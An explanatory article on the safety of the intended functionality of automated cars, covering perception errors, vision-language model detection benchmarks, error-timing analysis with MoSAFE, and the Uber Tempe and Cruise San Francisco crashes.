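| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system changed its label for the woman, it discarded the history of her movement. Keeping that history would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Even when a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the system wrongly predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history after a change of label.

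### Results on hard images

These cases show how perception goes wrong. To measure how often it does, researchers need many difficult images with known contents, but ordinary driving datasets contain few of them. Peng and colleagues created the PeSOTIF dataset in 2022 to provide such images. It has 1,126 images in two parts. One part shows scenes in poor viewing conditions, either natural, such as rain and snow, or added by hand, such as artificial glare. The other shows difficult objects, including overturned trucks.

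*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) uses PeSOTIF to compare ten large vision-language models with two conventional detectors. A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. The ten include Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao. The conventional detectors are YOLOv5, an established design common in industry, and the newer RT-DETRv4. The researchers asked each language model to list the objects in an image, choose one of eleven labels for each object, and give the coordinates of a box around it. They did not train the language models for the task.

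A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the box overlaps enough with the true box. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The main score, mAP50, requires an overlap of at least 0.5. It combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects the detector finds), and averages the result over the labels. The maximum is 1. A stricter score also averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is higher when the boxes fit tightly.

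| Images | Highest mAP50 | Highest recall | Highest strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gemini 3 (0.695) | Gemini 3 | RT-DETRv4 (0.420, against 0.407 for Gemini 3) |
| Natural bad conditions | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 and RT-DETRv4 about equal |
| Conditions added by hand | YOLOv5 | RT-DETRv4 | RT-DETRv4 |
| Difficult objects | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 | RT-DETRv4, by a small margin |

In natural rain, snow and poor light, the best language models exceeded YOLOv5's recall by more than 25 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models use the whole scene, which helps when local detail is poor. This does not fully explain the results, because using the whole scene should also have helped with the conditions added by hand, where the conventional detectors did better. The paper gives no cause for the reversal.

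The result also depended on a ruler that the researchers had drawn along the top and left edges of every image so that a model could read off coordinates. Without the ruler, Gemini 3's mAP50 fell from 0.695 to 0.525 and Doubao's from 0.535 to 0.391. Every other language model scored below 0.25, and RT-DETRv4 beat them all on every measure. A ruler is easy to add, so needing one is not a reason to dismiss the models. But the drop in scores shows that a car needs two separate abilities: recognising an object and locating it exactly.

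The comparison has other limits. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. Researchers have had access to PeSOTIF since 2022, so the language models may have been trained on some of its images. Zhou and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

### What an average score leaves out

An average over many images gives little weight to rare conditions. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, illustrates this. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a collection of a thousand unusual driving scenarios, treats night driving as rare because 88 per cent of nuScenes scenes are from the daytime. Suppose that a detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians by day and 60 per cent at night, and that pedestrians are equally common in both. Its average on such a dataset is

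$$0.88 \times 95 + 0.12 \times 60 = 90.8 \text{ per cent}.$$

Someone who sees only the 90.8 per cent would not guess that the detector misses two in five pedestrians after dark.

Averaging over labels can even hide a complete failure on one label. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, "person" is one of eleven equally weighted labels. A detector that scores 0.70 on every label has an mAP50 of 0.70, but so does a detector that scores 0.77 on the other ten labels and zero on people. The second detector would be useless for an emergency brake meant to protect pedestrians.

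The timing of errors also matters. Two detectors may each miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of video frames. If one misses every tenth frame, the tracking software can usually fill the gaps. If the other misses the pedestrian for a whole second out of every ten, a car moving at 50 km/h may travel 14 metres without detecting them. Tests on separate images, such as those in PeSOTIF, cannot reveal this difference.

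Standard scores also count a missed parked car in the distance as much as a missed car directly ahead. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the research on testing perception and concluded that nobody had found a satisfactory way to test it for safety. They note that UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to provide at least the rates of missed objects and ghost objects. These rates are more informative than a single average, but they do not show which misses would have mattered.

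The reference labels used to score a detector can be wrong too, so a detector may lose points for finding a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked. For *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) relabelled 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes by hand because other researchers had reported inaccuracies in the original annotations.

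### Whether larger models solve the problem

Large general models remove some weaknesses. They have learned from far more varied images than a street-scene dataset contains, which probably helps explain Gemini 3's good results on difficult objects. But size alone does not predict performance. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light and fast model, had a higher mAP50 than Grok 4 and Qwen 3-Max, which are much larger by the paper's figures.

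Huang and colleagues trained small, openly available models on hard cases. They had larger language models write 5,570 questions, with answers, about 1,114 PeSOTIF images. Some questions had a limited choice of answers, such as whether visibility was poor or how many vehicles were present, while others required an explanation of the risk. After this extra training, InternVL3-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, answered 64.8 per cent of the limited-choice questions correctly, up from 58.0 per cent, but still got more than a third wrong. The paper's summary reports this gain of 6.8 percentage points as an "11.8%" improvement, which is relative to the starting score.

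Another language model scored the answers to open questions out of five. The smallest model's average score rose from 3.84 to 4.30, while the larger InternVL3-8B's fell from 4.79 to 4.62. These scores are weaker evidence because language models both wrote the reference answers and graded the responses. People checked 595 samples from the dataset and found errors in 3 to 4 per cent.

In the paper's road scene with headlight glare, the model correctly described the reduced visibility and recommended slowing down. However, it had been asked to look for perception risks, and it did not mention the electric bicycle. In another scene, a child was hiding in a flattened box on the road with only part of a foot visible. The model warned that a car's sensors might misinterpret the boxes, but it did not identify the child. The human driver stopped in time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the part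 of the model that encodes images may lack the capacity to pick out such small details.

In bad weather, models are also generally cautious but poor on detail. Yan and colleagues built more than 13,000 test questions from real drives, many of them in fog, rain or snow. They gave each model a camera image and the lidar and radar data, drawn as overhead maps.

| Task (per cent correct) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
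|---|---|---|
| Judge how well a given sensor can observe an object | 43.6 | 54.5 |
| Choose the sensor with the most reliable view | 19.4 | 27.7 |
| Identify the object or area of greatest risk | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| Choose a cautious action | 92.2 | 99.8 |

The high scores for caution may partly reflect the multiple-choice format, which makes a cautious option easy to spot. The low scores for comparing sensors are more worrying, because a system that combines sensors has to know which one to trust. Gemini's lead should be interpreted with some care, because the researchers used the same model to refine the questions and labels before people checked them.

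Size again had no consistent effect. On the tasks about what the sensors could observe, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL averaged 41.4 per cent and the 8-billion version 21.8 per cent. The smaller version of InternVL3 did better, averaging 44.8 per cent with 8 billion parameters against 40.8 per cent with 38 billion. Training made a larger difference. After Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data from normal and bad weather, its score for judging a given sensor's view rose from 41.3 to 66.3 per cent.

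Mahawatta Dona and colleagues list three errors that language models can make: reporting an object that is not there, missing one that is, and refusing to process the image at all. Conventional detectors also report absent objects and miss real ones, but a refusal leaves the car with no answer. A false radar detection usually starts with a real echo, whereas a language model may report an absent object because such objects often appear in descriptions of similar streets. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes cases in which a driving model relied on such associations and gave answers that the image did not support.

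Models vary widely in how often they describe objects that are not there. Nguyen and colleagues found invented objects in 60 to 72 per cent of the descriptions that the driving model ORION produced in scenes with pedestrians. The rates for two Alpamayo models were between 3 and 21 per cent. ORION's training data came from the same simulator as the test scenes, so unfamiliar images cannot explain its higher rate. A model's answers can also be inconsistent. When Huang and colleagues asked a model three times whether a certain object was in an image, it answered yes once and no twice.

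Large vision-language models are also slow. The fastest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with one billion parameters, took an average of 0.59 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 2.16 seconds on the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres in 0.59 seconds and 30 metres in 2.16 seconds. When the researchers sent the model every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, requests either queued up or, with 30 running at once, took about 3.5 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues conclude that large vision-language models are currently too slow to replace conventional detectors, and recommend using them for a second opinion on unusual scenes.

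Tests of complete driving models in 2026 show that rare scenes remain difficult. *BLUE* (2026) presents a camera-based model that completed 59.0 per cent of *Fail2Drive*'s unfamiliar scenarios, such as animals crossing and fully blocked roads, compared with 55.0 per cent for the model it builds on. A hand-written program with direct access to the simulator's data completed 95.3 per cent, so most of the scenarios were solvable with an accurate picture of the scene. The gap could also reflect poor decisions, since the learned models had to choose what to do as well as perceive the scene.

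The study by Theodoridis and colleagues separates these two problems more clearly. In 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images, a standard detector found the pedestrians and cars the researchers had inserted, so the objects were easy to recognise. The six driving models in most cases still planned paths that hit them. When the object was a pedestrian, the Alpamayo models often named the hazard in their written reasoning but did not brake or steer enough to avoid it.

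## How a misreading becomes a dangerous action

An object detector that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 lists of objects an hour. Some will be wrong, but very few of these errors hurt anyone. Missing a litter bin on the pavement makes no difference to a car that stays in its lane. Missing a pedestrian 100 metres ahead is usually harmless too if the detector finds the person a moment later, because the car still has room to stop.

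In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima of the parts supplier DENSO analyse errors as sequences in time. STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, adds these sequences to ISO's chain from functional insufficiency to harm. MoSAFE, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors, is a method for identifying which sequences are dangerous.

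STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect detection, what happens after a missed detection, or both. The colour of a stopped car may influence whether a detector finds it, but not what happens if the approaching car fails to brake. A slippery road lengthens the stopping distance but leaves the camera image much the same. The position of the stopped car affects both.

The planning software can compensate for some errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated that if a car approaching a stopped vehicle always braked 14 per cent less than it should, it would pass its intended stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. The overshoot is small because the planner keeps recalculating the necessary braking from the remaining distance. Even at half the necessary braking, the car would overshoot by less than 2 metres, which is safe if it was aiming to stop 5 metres behind the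 vehicle.

Planning and prediction can also introduce errors. These are harder to define than perception errors because there is no single correct answer to compare a prediction with at the time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say software makes a prediction error if it leaves out a likely future, for example by ruling out that another vehicle will turn.

### One frame and two seconds

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and stands in the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or $v = 13.9$ metres per second. The car can brake at $a = 8$ m/s² and needs half a second to respond once the detector finds the pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian for the first $t$ seconds, the car stops in time only if

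$$d > v\,(t + 0.5) + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes. The second is the braking distance, about 12 metres. With ten frames a second, missing one frame costs 1.4 metres and missing two seconds costs 28 metres.

| Distance when the pedestrian appears | Detected at once | Missed for one frame | Missed for two seconds |
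|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Stops 81 m short | Stops 80 m short | Stops 53 m short |
| 40 m | Stops 21 m short | Stops 20 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 37 km/h |
| 20 m | Stops 1 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 9 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

At 40 metres, the missed frame is harmless, but the two-second miss could be fatal. Even a single missed frame can be dangerous at closer range, because the longest safe miss falls from 5.8 seconds at 100 metres to 1.5 seconds at 40 metres and 0.07 seconds at 20 metres.

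If the car had already been tracking the pedestrian, its software would probably have compensated for one missed frame. The pedestrian may also prevent the collision by jumping back, or a driver by braking, although a robotaxi has no driver.

### From a crash back to an error rate

MoSAFE starts with the crash and works backwards. In its main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stopped vehicle. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind. At every moment the planner calculates the braking it needs from its speed $v$ and its distance $d$ to the vehicle:

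$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2(d-5)}.$$

The analyst first confirms that this plan is safe when the car perceives everything correctly, then interrupts the braking in the model. The analyst assumes that the car speeds up again during each interruption, so $a_{\text{req}}$ rises. If the interruptions last long enough, even the maximum braking of 8 m/s² cannot prevent a collision.

The speed of an impact depends on when interruptions happen as well as how long they last. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds can lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but so can a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore consider only the total duration and assume the worst timing. On that assumption, the cars cannot touch if the total is below 1.97 seconds, and a crash in the most severe injury class becomes possible above 3.57 seconds. The injury classes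 are for belted people in the front seats of the approaching car, so they would greatly understate the danger to a pedestrian.

The analyst then traces the lost braking back through the software, finding for each component all the input errors that would produce the dangerous output, a set known as the weakest precondition. This is easy for the planner, which stops braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle ahead. The tracker is more complicated because it keeps reporting a vehicle until the detector has missed it for a certain number of frames in a row, so it can hide missed detections but never adds any. Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace the exact set with a larger, simpler one, made up of every sequence in which the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames of the approach. Many of these sequences are harmless, so the resulting limit is stricter than necessary.

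A fault tree records these links. Engineers have long used such diagrams to trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, usually single events such as a broken sensor. In MoSAFE, the causes are patterns of errors over time. In one tree, dangerous braking can result from missing the vehicle too often or from underestimating the car's own speed. If the two are independent and rare, their probabilities nearly add up:

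$$P(\text{dangerous braking}) \approx P(\text{too many misses}) + P(\text{speed estimate too low}).$$

The backward analysis stops at the detector, because engineers cannot work back through a neural network to describe every image that it would get wrong. They estimate the probability of the dangerous pattern by testing and compare it with an upper limit. Let $\lambda$ be the number of crashes per kilometre that the developers accept from this type of scenario, and $r$ the number of such scenarios the car meets per kilometre. If they cautiously assume that every dangerous pattern causes a crash, the limit is

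$$P(\text{19 or more misses in 150 frames}) \leq \frac{\lambda}{r}.$$

For example, if they accept one crash per 100 million kilometres and the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 10 kilometres, the pattern can occur in at most one in 10 million approaches.

This limit is very different from a limit on the average error rate. A detector that independently misses each frame 1 per cent of the time has a less than one in 100 trillion chance of missing 19 or more out of 150. Another detector might find every ordinary vehicle but never an overturned lorry. If one stopped vehicle in 100 is an overturned lorry, this detector also misses 1 per cent of frames, but it produces the dangerous pattern in one approach out of 100.

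Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method with real driving software, WISE-ADS, in a detailed simulator. Adjusted to that car, the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused one in 17 per cent of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model's limit was lower mainly because it was based on harder acceleration than the car produced. The paper sets the danger threshold at 24 misses within 56 frames, which gives up the model's safety margin. No collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent, so a careful developer would have reason to stay with 16.

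The method also requires engineers to understand the values passed between components. In a driving model that consists mainly of neural networks, these values have no clear meaning for a human, so an engineer cannot say which of them would be wrong. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that their backward reasoning does not apply to such systems.

### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's test car in Tempe detected the woman early and continued to track her, so counting missed detections would not have revealed the danger. The car's perception software kept changing how it classified her, and its specification made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Together, these problems kept the system from recognising an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened.

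For the next second, the car did not brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, for emergencies that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid increase in braking. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

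After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 63 km/h. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the system recognised the emergency, and the brakes had reached that rate at once, the impact speed would have been roughly 28 km/h. She would also have had more time to get clear.

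The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but the British test organisation Thatcham Research tested the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

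The last safeguard was the safety driver. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down toward the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and it named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

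Uber had done little to ensure its drivers paid attention. About five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from each test car, partly to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB cites extensive research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

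The driving system reported no failures, investigators found no relevant mechanical defect, and action suppression worked as Uber had designed it. But the specification left out a hazard that Uber already knew about. Its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, the company trained them for it, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The design also relied on a person whose attention the company seldom checked.

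### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Most of what is public about the crash comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. Cruise says it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from the two firms' reports and recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, they contain much that is unfavourable to Cruise.

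| Seconds from impact | Event | The Cruise car's response |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 to -5.3 | The woman crosses its lane against the signal | Speeds up from 9 to 22 km/h, predicting that she will be gone in time |
| -4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | Does not consider a collision between them |
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Keeps going at about 28 km/h |
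| -0.78 | She enters its lane, less than 7 metres ahead | Does not brake yet |
| -0.25 | She is directly ahead | Sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath | Starts moving again 0.05 seconds later |
| 8.8 | It has dragged her about 6 metres | Stops for good |

The perception failures began after the Nissan hit her. The self-driving car's software classified her correctly only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The car braked because it detected something in the road ahead. At the moment of contact, the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, which contributed to the software misjudging where she was. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

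Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. But according to Koopman, Exponent also found that the car would have missed the pedestrian entirely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. So even if nobody could have foreseen where the Nissan would throw her, the car was slow to react.

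The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan without accounting for the possibility that they might collide. It did not account for the fact that a person who disappears from tracking beside the car is probably still close by. Both gaps are best described as insufficiencies of specification. Speeding up while the woman was in the car's lane was a driving choice, which Koopman considers inconsistent with California's rule that drivers must slow down or take other care when approaching someone in a crosswalk.

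The most harmful design choice was to have the car pull over after some collisions. Cruise had programmed it to do this to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the car continued because it was wrong about the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position. The car acted on its assessment of the impact almost at once, with no second check required before it moved, whereas in the braking example the detector had to miss a vehicle for about two seconds before a crash became possible.

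Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their approval, and suggests that Cruise may have been encouraged to make its cars move quickly because earlier ones were criticised for blocking traffic. The car stopped because the woman's legs made a wheel slip, which the software classified as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

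Cruise had also removed the safety drivers from its cars, too early in Koopman's view. A person in the car could have stopped it from moving again and might have slowed it before the first impact. After the crash, staff called the idea that the car should have tracked a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise kept its other cars on the road and did not volunteer information about the dragging to all its regulators. This left other people exposed to the same design and contributed to the suspension of Cruise's permits three weeks later.

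Exponent reported that it had identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies instead. The finding seems fair for the sensors, brakes and computers, but is less convincing for the software and its data. Exponent itself found that a mapping error had contributed to the car's decision to move, and an incorrect map is closer to a systematic fault than to a limit of capability.

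When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it described the software's behaviour after a collision as a "defect", according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. This does not contradict Exponent's finding. The US vehicle safety act, which the NTSB quotes, covers unreasonable risk from a vehicle's "design, construction or performance", so software can be legally defective even when it works as designed.

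## The four scenario areas and the search for triggering conditions

Crashes revealed what the developers of the Uber and Cruise systems had left out of their designs. ISO wrote its standard to help developers find such gaps before anyone is hurt. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the system can behave hazardously in it. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that connect them.

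| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at noon and the car stops | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in thick fog, which the developers know the camera cannot see through |
| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian crosses in a costume that nobody tested, and the car stops anyway | Area 3: a pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun, which nobody tested, and the car does not stop |

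*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US Department of Transportation, takes "unknown" to mean unknown to the system's designers. It adds that the process does not try to identify area 4 scenarios, since the system already handles them. In practice, developers who look for area 3 scenarios will mostly find area 4 scenarios, because they cannot tell the two apart until they have tried them.

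Low sun is an example of how a scenario moves between areas. Suppose a company is developing an automated car that relies on cameras to recognise people. Its engineers have tested the car with pedestrians at noon and at night, but never with a person directly in front of the rising sun. One October morning, a test car is driving east along a city street at 50 km/h when a woman crosses. The glare hides her outline, and the car does not detect her until she is 10 metres away, by which time the test driver has already braked.

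The scenario was in area 3 until that morning. The engineers then repeat the crossing with a dummy on a closed track and find that the detector fails whenever the sun is within a few degrees of the person. The scenario is now in area 2, but the car is as dangerous as before, and only a change to the car can move the scenario to area 1.

With the half-second delay and the braking assumed in the earlier stopping example, the car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. The engineers could therefore make it slow to 30 km/h when it drives toward a low sun, which it can predict from the date, the time and its heading. If new tests confirm that it now stops in time, the scenario belongs in area 1.

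### The process in ISO 21448

ISO arranges the work in a loop:

1. Specify the function, including where the car may operate, which sensors it has and which of their limits are already familiar.
2. Identify the hazards that the car's behaviour could cause, and set the acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable.
3. Search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.
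4. Modify the function to reduce the risk.
5. Test the modified system in the known hazardous scenarios.
6. Explore unknown scenarios, for example with long drives and randomised simulations.
7. Decide whether the residual risk, which remains after all these measures, is low enough for release.

Setting the acceptance criterion early makes it harder for developers to choose a target that fits their results. They return to an earlier step when they modify the system or discover a new scenario. They may also have to do so when they choose a particular camera or radar, since each model has limitations they could not account for in the first analysis.

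Passing a test in step 5 may mean little if the car did the right thing by accident. Becker and colleagues give the example of a road with stray markings, where the software might follow the correct lane line by chance despite having little confidence in that line. A tester therefore needs to check the software's internal values as well as the car's path.

Becker and colleagues also stress Koopman and Wagner's distinction between driving to discover new scenarios and driving to demonstrate that the car is safe. If the demonstration keeps turning up new hazardous scenarios, the earlier search was inadequate or something else is wrong with the validation. The experts they interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to empty area 3, which leaves the problem of estimating the risk that remains.

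### Changing the system

Developers can improve the car's sensing, restrict what the car does, or give control to a person. Each option has advantages and drawbacks, as the low sun example shows.

Better sensing, such as a camera that handles stronger contrast or an added radar, would keep the car useful in all light, though radar gives a coarser picture. Developers can also retrain the detector on images with glare, provided the pedestrian is still visible in them.

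A restriction, such as the lower speed, is often quicker to introduce, but as with the operational design domain, the car has to recognise when the restriction applies. Becker and colleagues consider barring an automated car from reversible motorway lanes that have no barrier against oncoming traffic. A driver may not know what counts as an adequate barrier, so the car has to work this out from its maps, camera and radar. Restrictions are therefore most reliable when they depend on something easy to measure, such as the position of the sun, which the car can calculate, rather than on something like black ice, which a camera may miss.

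Giving control to a person takes time. At 50 km/h, the car in the example covers the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so nobody could take over after the system detects the woman. The car would have to request a takeover when the glare begins, but the driver would be looking into the same sun. Becker and colleagues propose basing the time allowed for a takeover on how attentive the driver is. They also list hazards that handovers can create, such as a car that returns control when its countdown ends even if the driver isn't paying attention.

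### Methods of searching

Many searches start from a hazard and work back to its causes. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does this by treating an accident as a control problem, which can occur even when no part is broken. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes its four steps.

For the automated car, the analysis begins with a loss, such as a pedestrian's death, and a hazard that could lead to it, such as the car being too close to a person to stop. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. The planning software, for example, commands the brakes and depends on the detector for information about the road. Next, the analyst considers whether each command would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order,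 too long or cut short. A brake command that comes two seconds late would be dangerous. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why the software might brake late.

A broken cable or a low sun could delay the command. Under the division Becker and colleagues use, functional safety work covers the cable and SOTIF work covers the sun, so a single analysis can serve both standards.

The list of ways a command can go wrong is a set of guide words, short prompts that make the analyst consider one deviation after another. Hazard and operability studies, an older method from the chemical industry, use words such as "more", "less" and "late". For drivers, the 2019 version of ISO's document suggests prompts such as "not understanding" and "false recognition". Guide words make an analyst less likely to skip a possibility, but someone still has to think of the specific triggering conditions, such as the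 sun.

Fault trees, like the one in MoSAFE, also work backwards, and analysts can include conditions in the surroundings among the causes. If a car brakes when either its camera or its radar reports a person, it might miss a pedestrian only when the sun dazzles the camera and a parked van hides her from the radar. Multiplying the probabilities of the causes would be misleading if they are related, as with two cameras facing the same sun. Rain, for instance, affects several sensors and the brakes at once.

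Analysts can also start from a catalogue of conditions and work forward to their effects. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did this for a test robot with four lidars and an emergency brake. They began with the simplest case, a dry road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They then added one condition at a time from a database that includes, for example, light, medium and heavy levels of rain, snow and fog. They considered whether each condition would affect the sensors, the software that interprets the data, the decision to brake or the brakes.

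The robot brakes when the distance to the object falls to

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake}}},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ the most it could accelerate before responding and $a_{\text{brake}}$ the braking it can rely on. With the paper's values of 50 km/h, one second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If heavy rain reduced the braking to 3 m/s², the robot would need up to 57 metres and could hit the object. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues propose that the robot detect rain and adjust the formula. Heavy fog has a different effect. The lidars may register the fog itself as an obstacle, so the robot brakes for nothing.

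Adding one condition at a time makes the cause of a problem clear, but some problems arise only when conditions combine. A low sun may be harmless on a dry road but blinding on a wet one. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 20 conditions that can each be low or high, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Combinatorial testing instead covers every pair of values. Each test sets all 20 conditions and so covers 190 pairs, which means as few as eight well-chosen tests can be enough. These tests can still miss a hazard that needs three particular conditions. Patel and colleagues also note that a published method of this kind depends on experts to choose the parameters, so the tests won't cover any condition the experts leave out.

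A simulator can run far more scenarios than a test car can meet. In a random search, a program picks positions, speeds and weather at random, which covers the possibilities broadly but wastes most runs on easy cases. A guided search uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. For example, it might move the simulated sun a little closer to the pedestrian. When a road test reveals a new type of scenario, engineers can produce many variations of it in the simulator.

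Records from the road contain combinations of conditions that people would be unlikely to think of. Becker and colleagues used the categories of the US database of fatal crashes to help assemble a list of 210 scenario variables, including crosswinds, swaying trailers and cyclists without lights. The list helped them see that a car that follows the vehicle in front when lane markings disappear is at risk if that vehicle is swerving. But the database mainly describes crashes with human drivers, so it is a poor guide to scenes that are easy for people and hard for a camera. Manufacturers learn about those scenes mostly by monitoring their own cars in use.

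Language models can do some of the analyst's work, but they need supervision. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o for an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50 with its help. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a benchmark built from 3,000 hazard analyses by car-industry engineers. The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for assigning the overall risk class under ISO 26262, measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally. Telling the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of hazards that they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them, but no model scored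 above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how a hazardous event comes about. The benchmark covers a single malfunction, unintended drive force, so it does not directly test the search for triggering conditions, and newer models may do better.

### Three applied studies

Becker and colleagues analysed a generic "highway chauffeur", a Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes on a motorway. They identified four hazards: leaving the lane, moving into an occupied space, getting stuck between lanes, and interfering with a more important safety system. They used an STPA and the limitations of the sensors and software to derive 59 triggering events that involve the system and 22 that involve foreseeable misuse or confusion by the driver. They then proposed 126 countermeasures.

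These numbers are better evidence of the method's productivity than of any car's safety. The study was analytical, with no simulation or testing, and many of the countermeasures leave out the key number, for example by requiring a detection rate of "TBD percent". Many of the 59 events also describe a wrong output, such as software that puts a lane line in the wrong place, without naming anything in the surroundings that would cause it. Under the 2022 standard's definitions, these are output insufficiencies. The list is therefore a good starting point for a search, but a developer would still have to find many of the actual triggering conditions.

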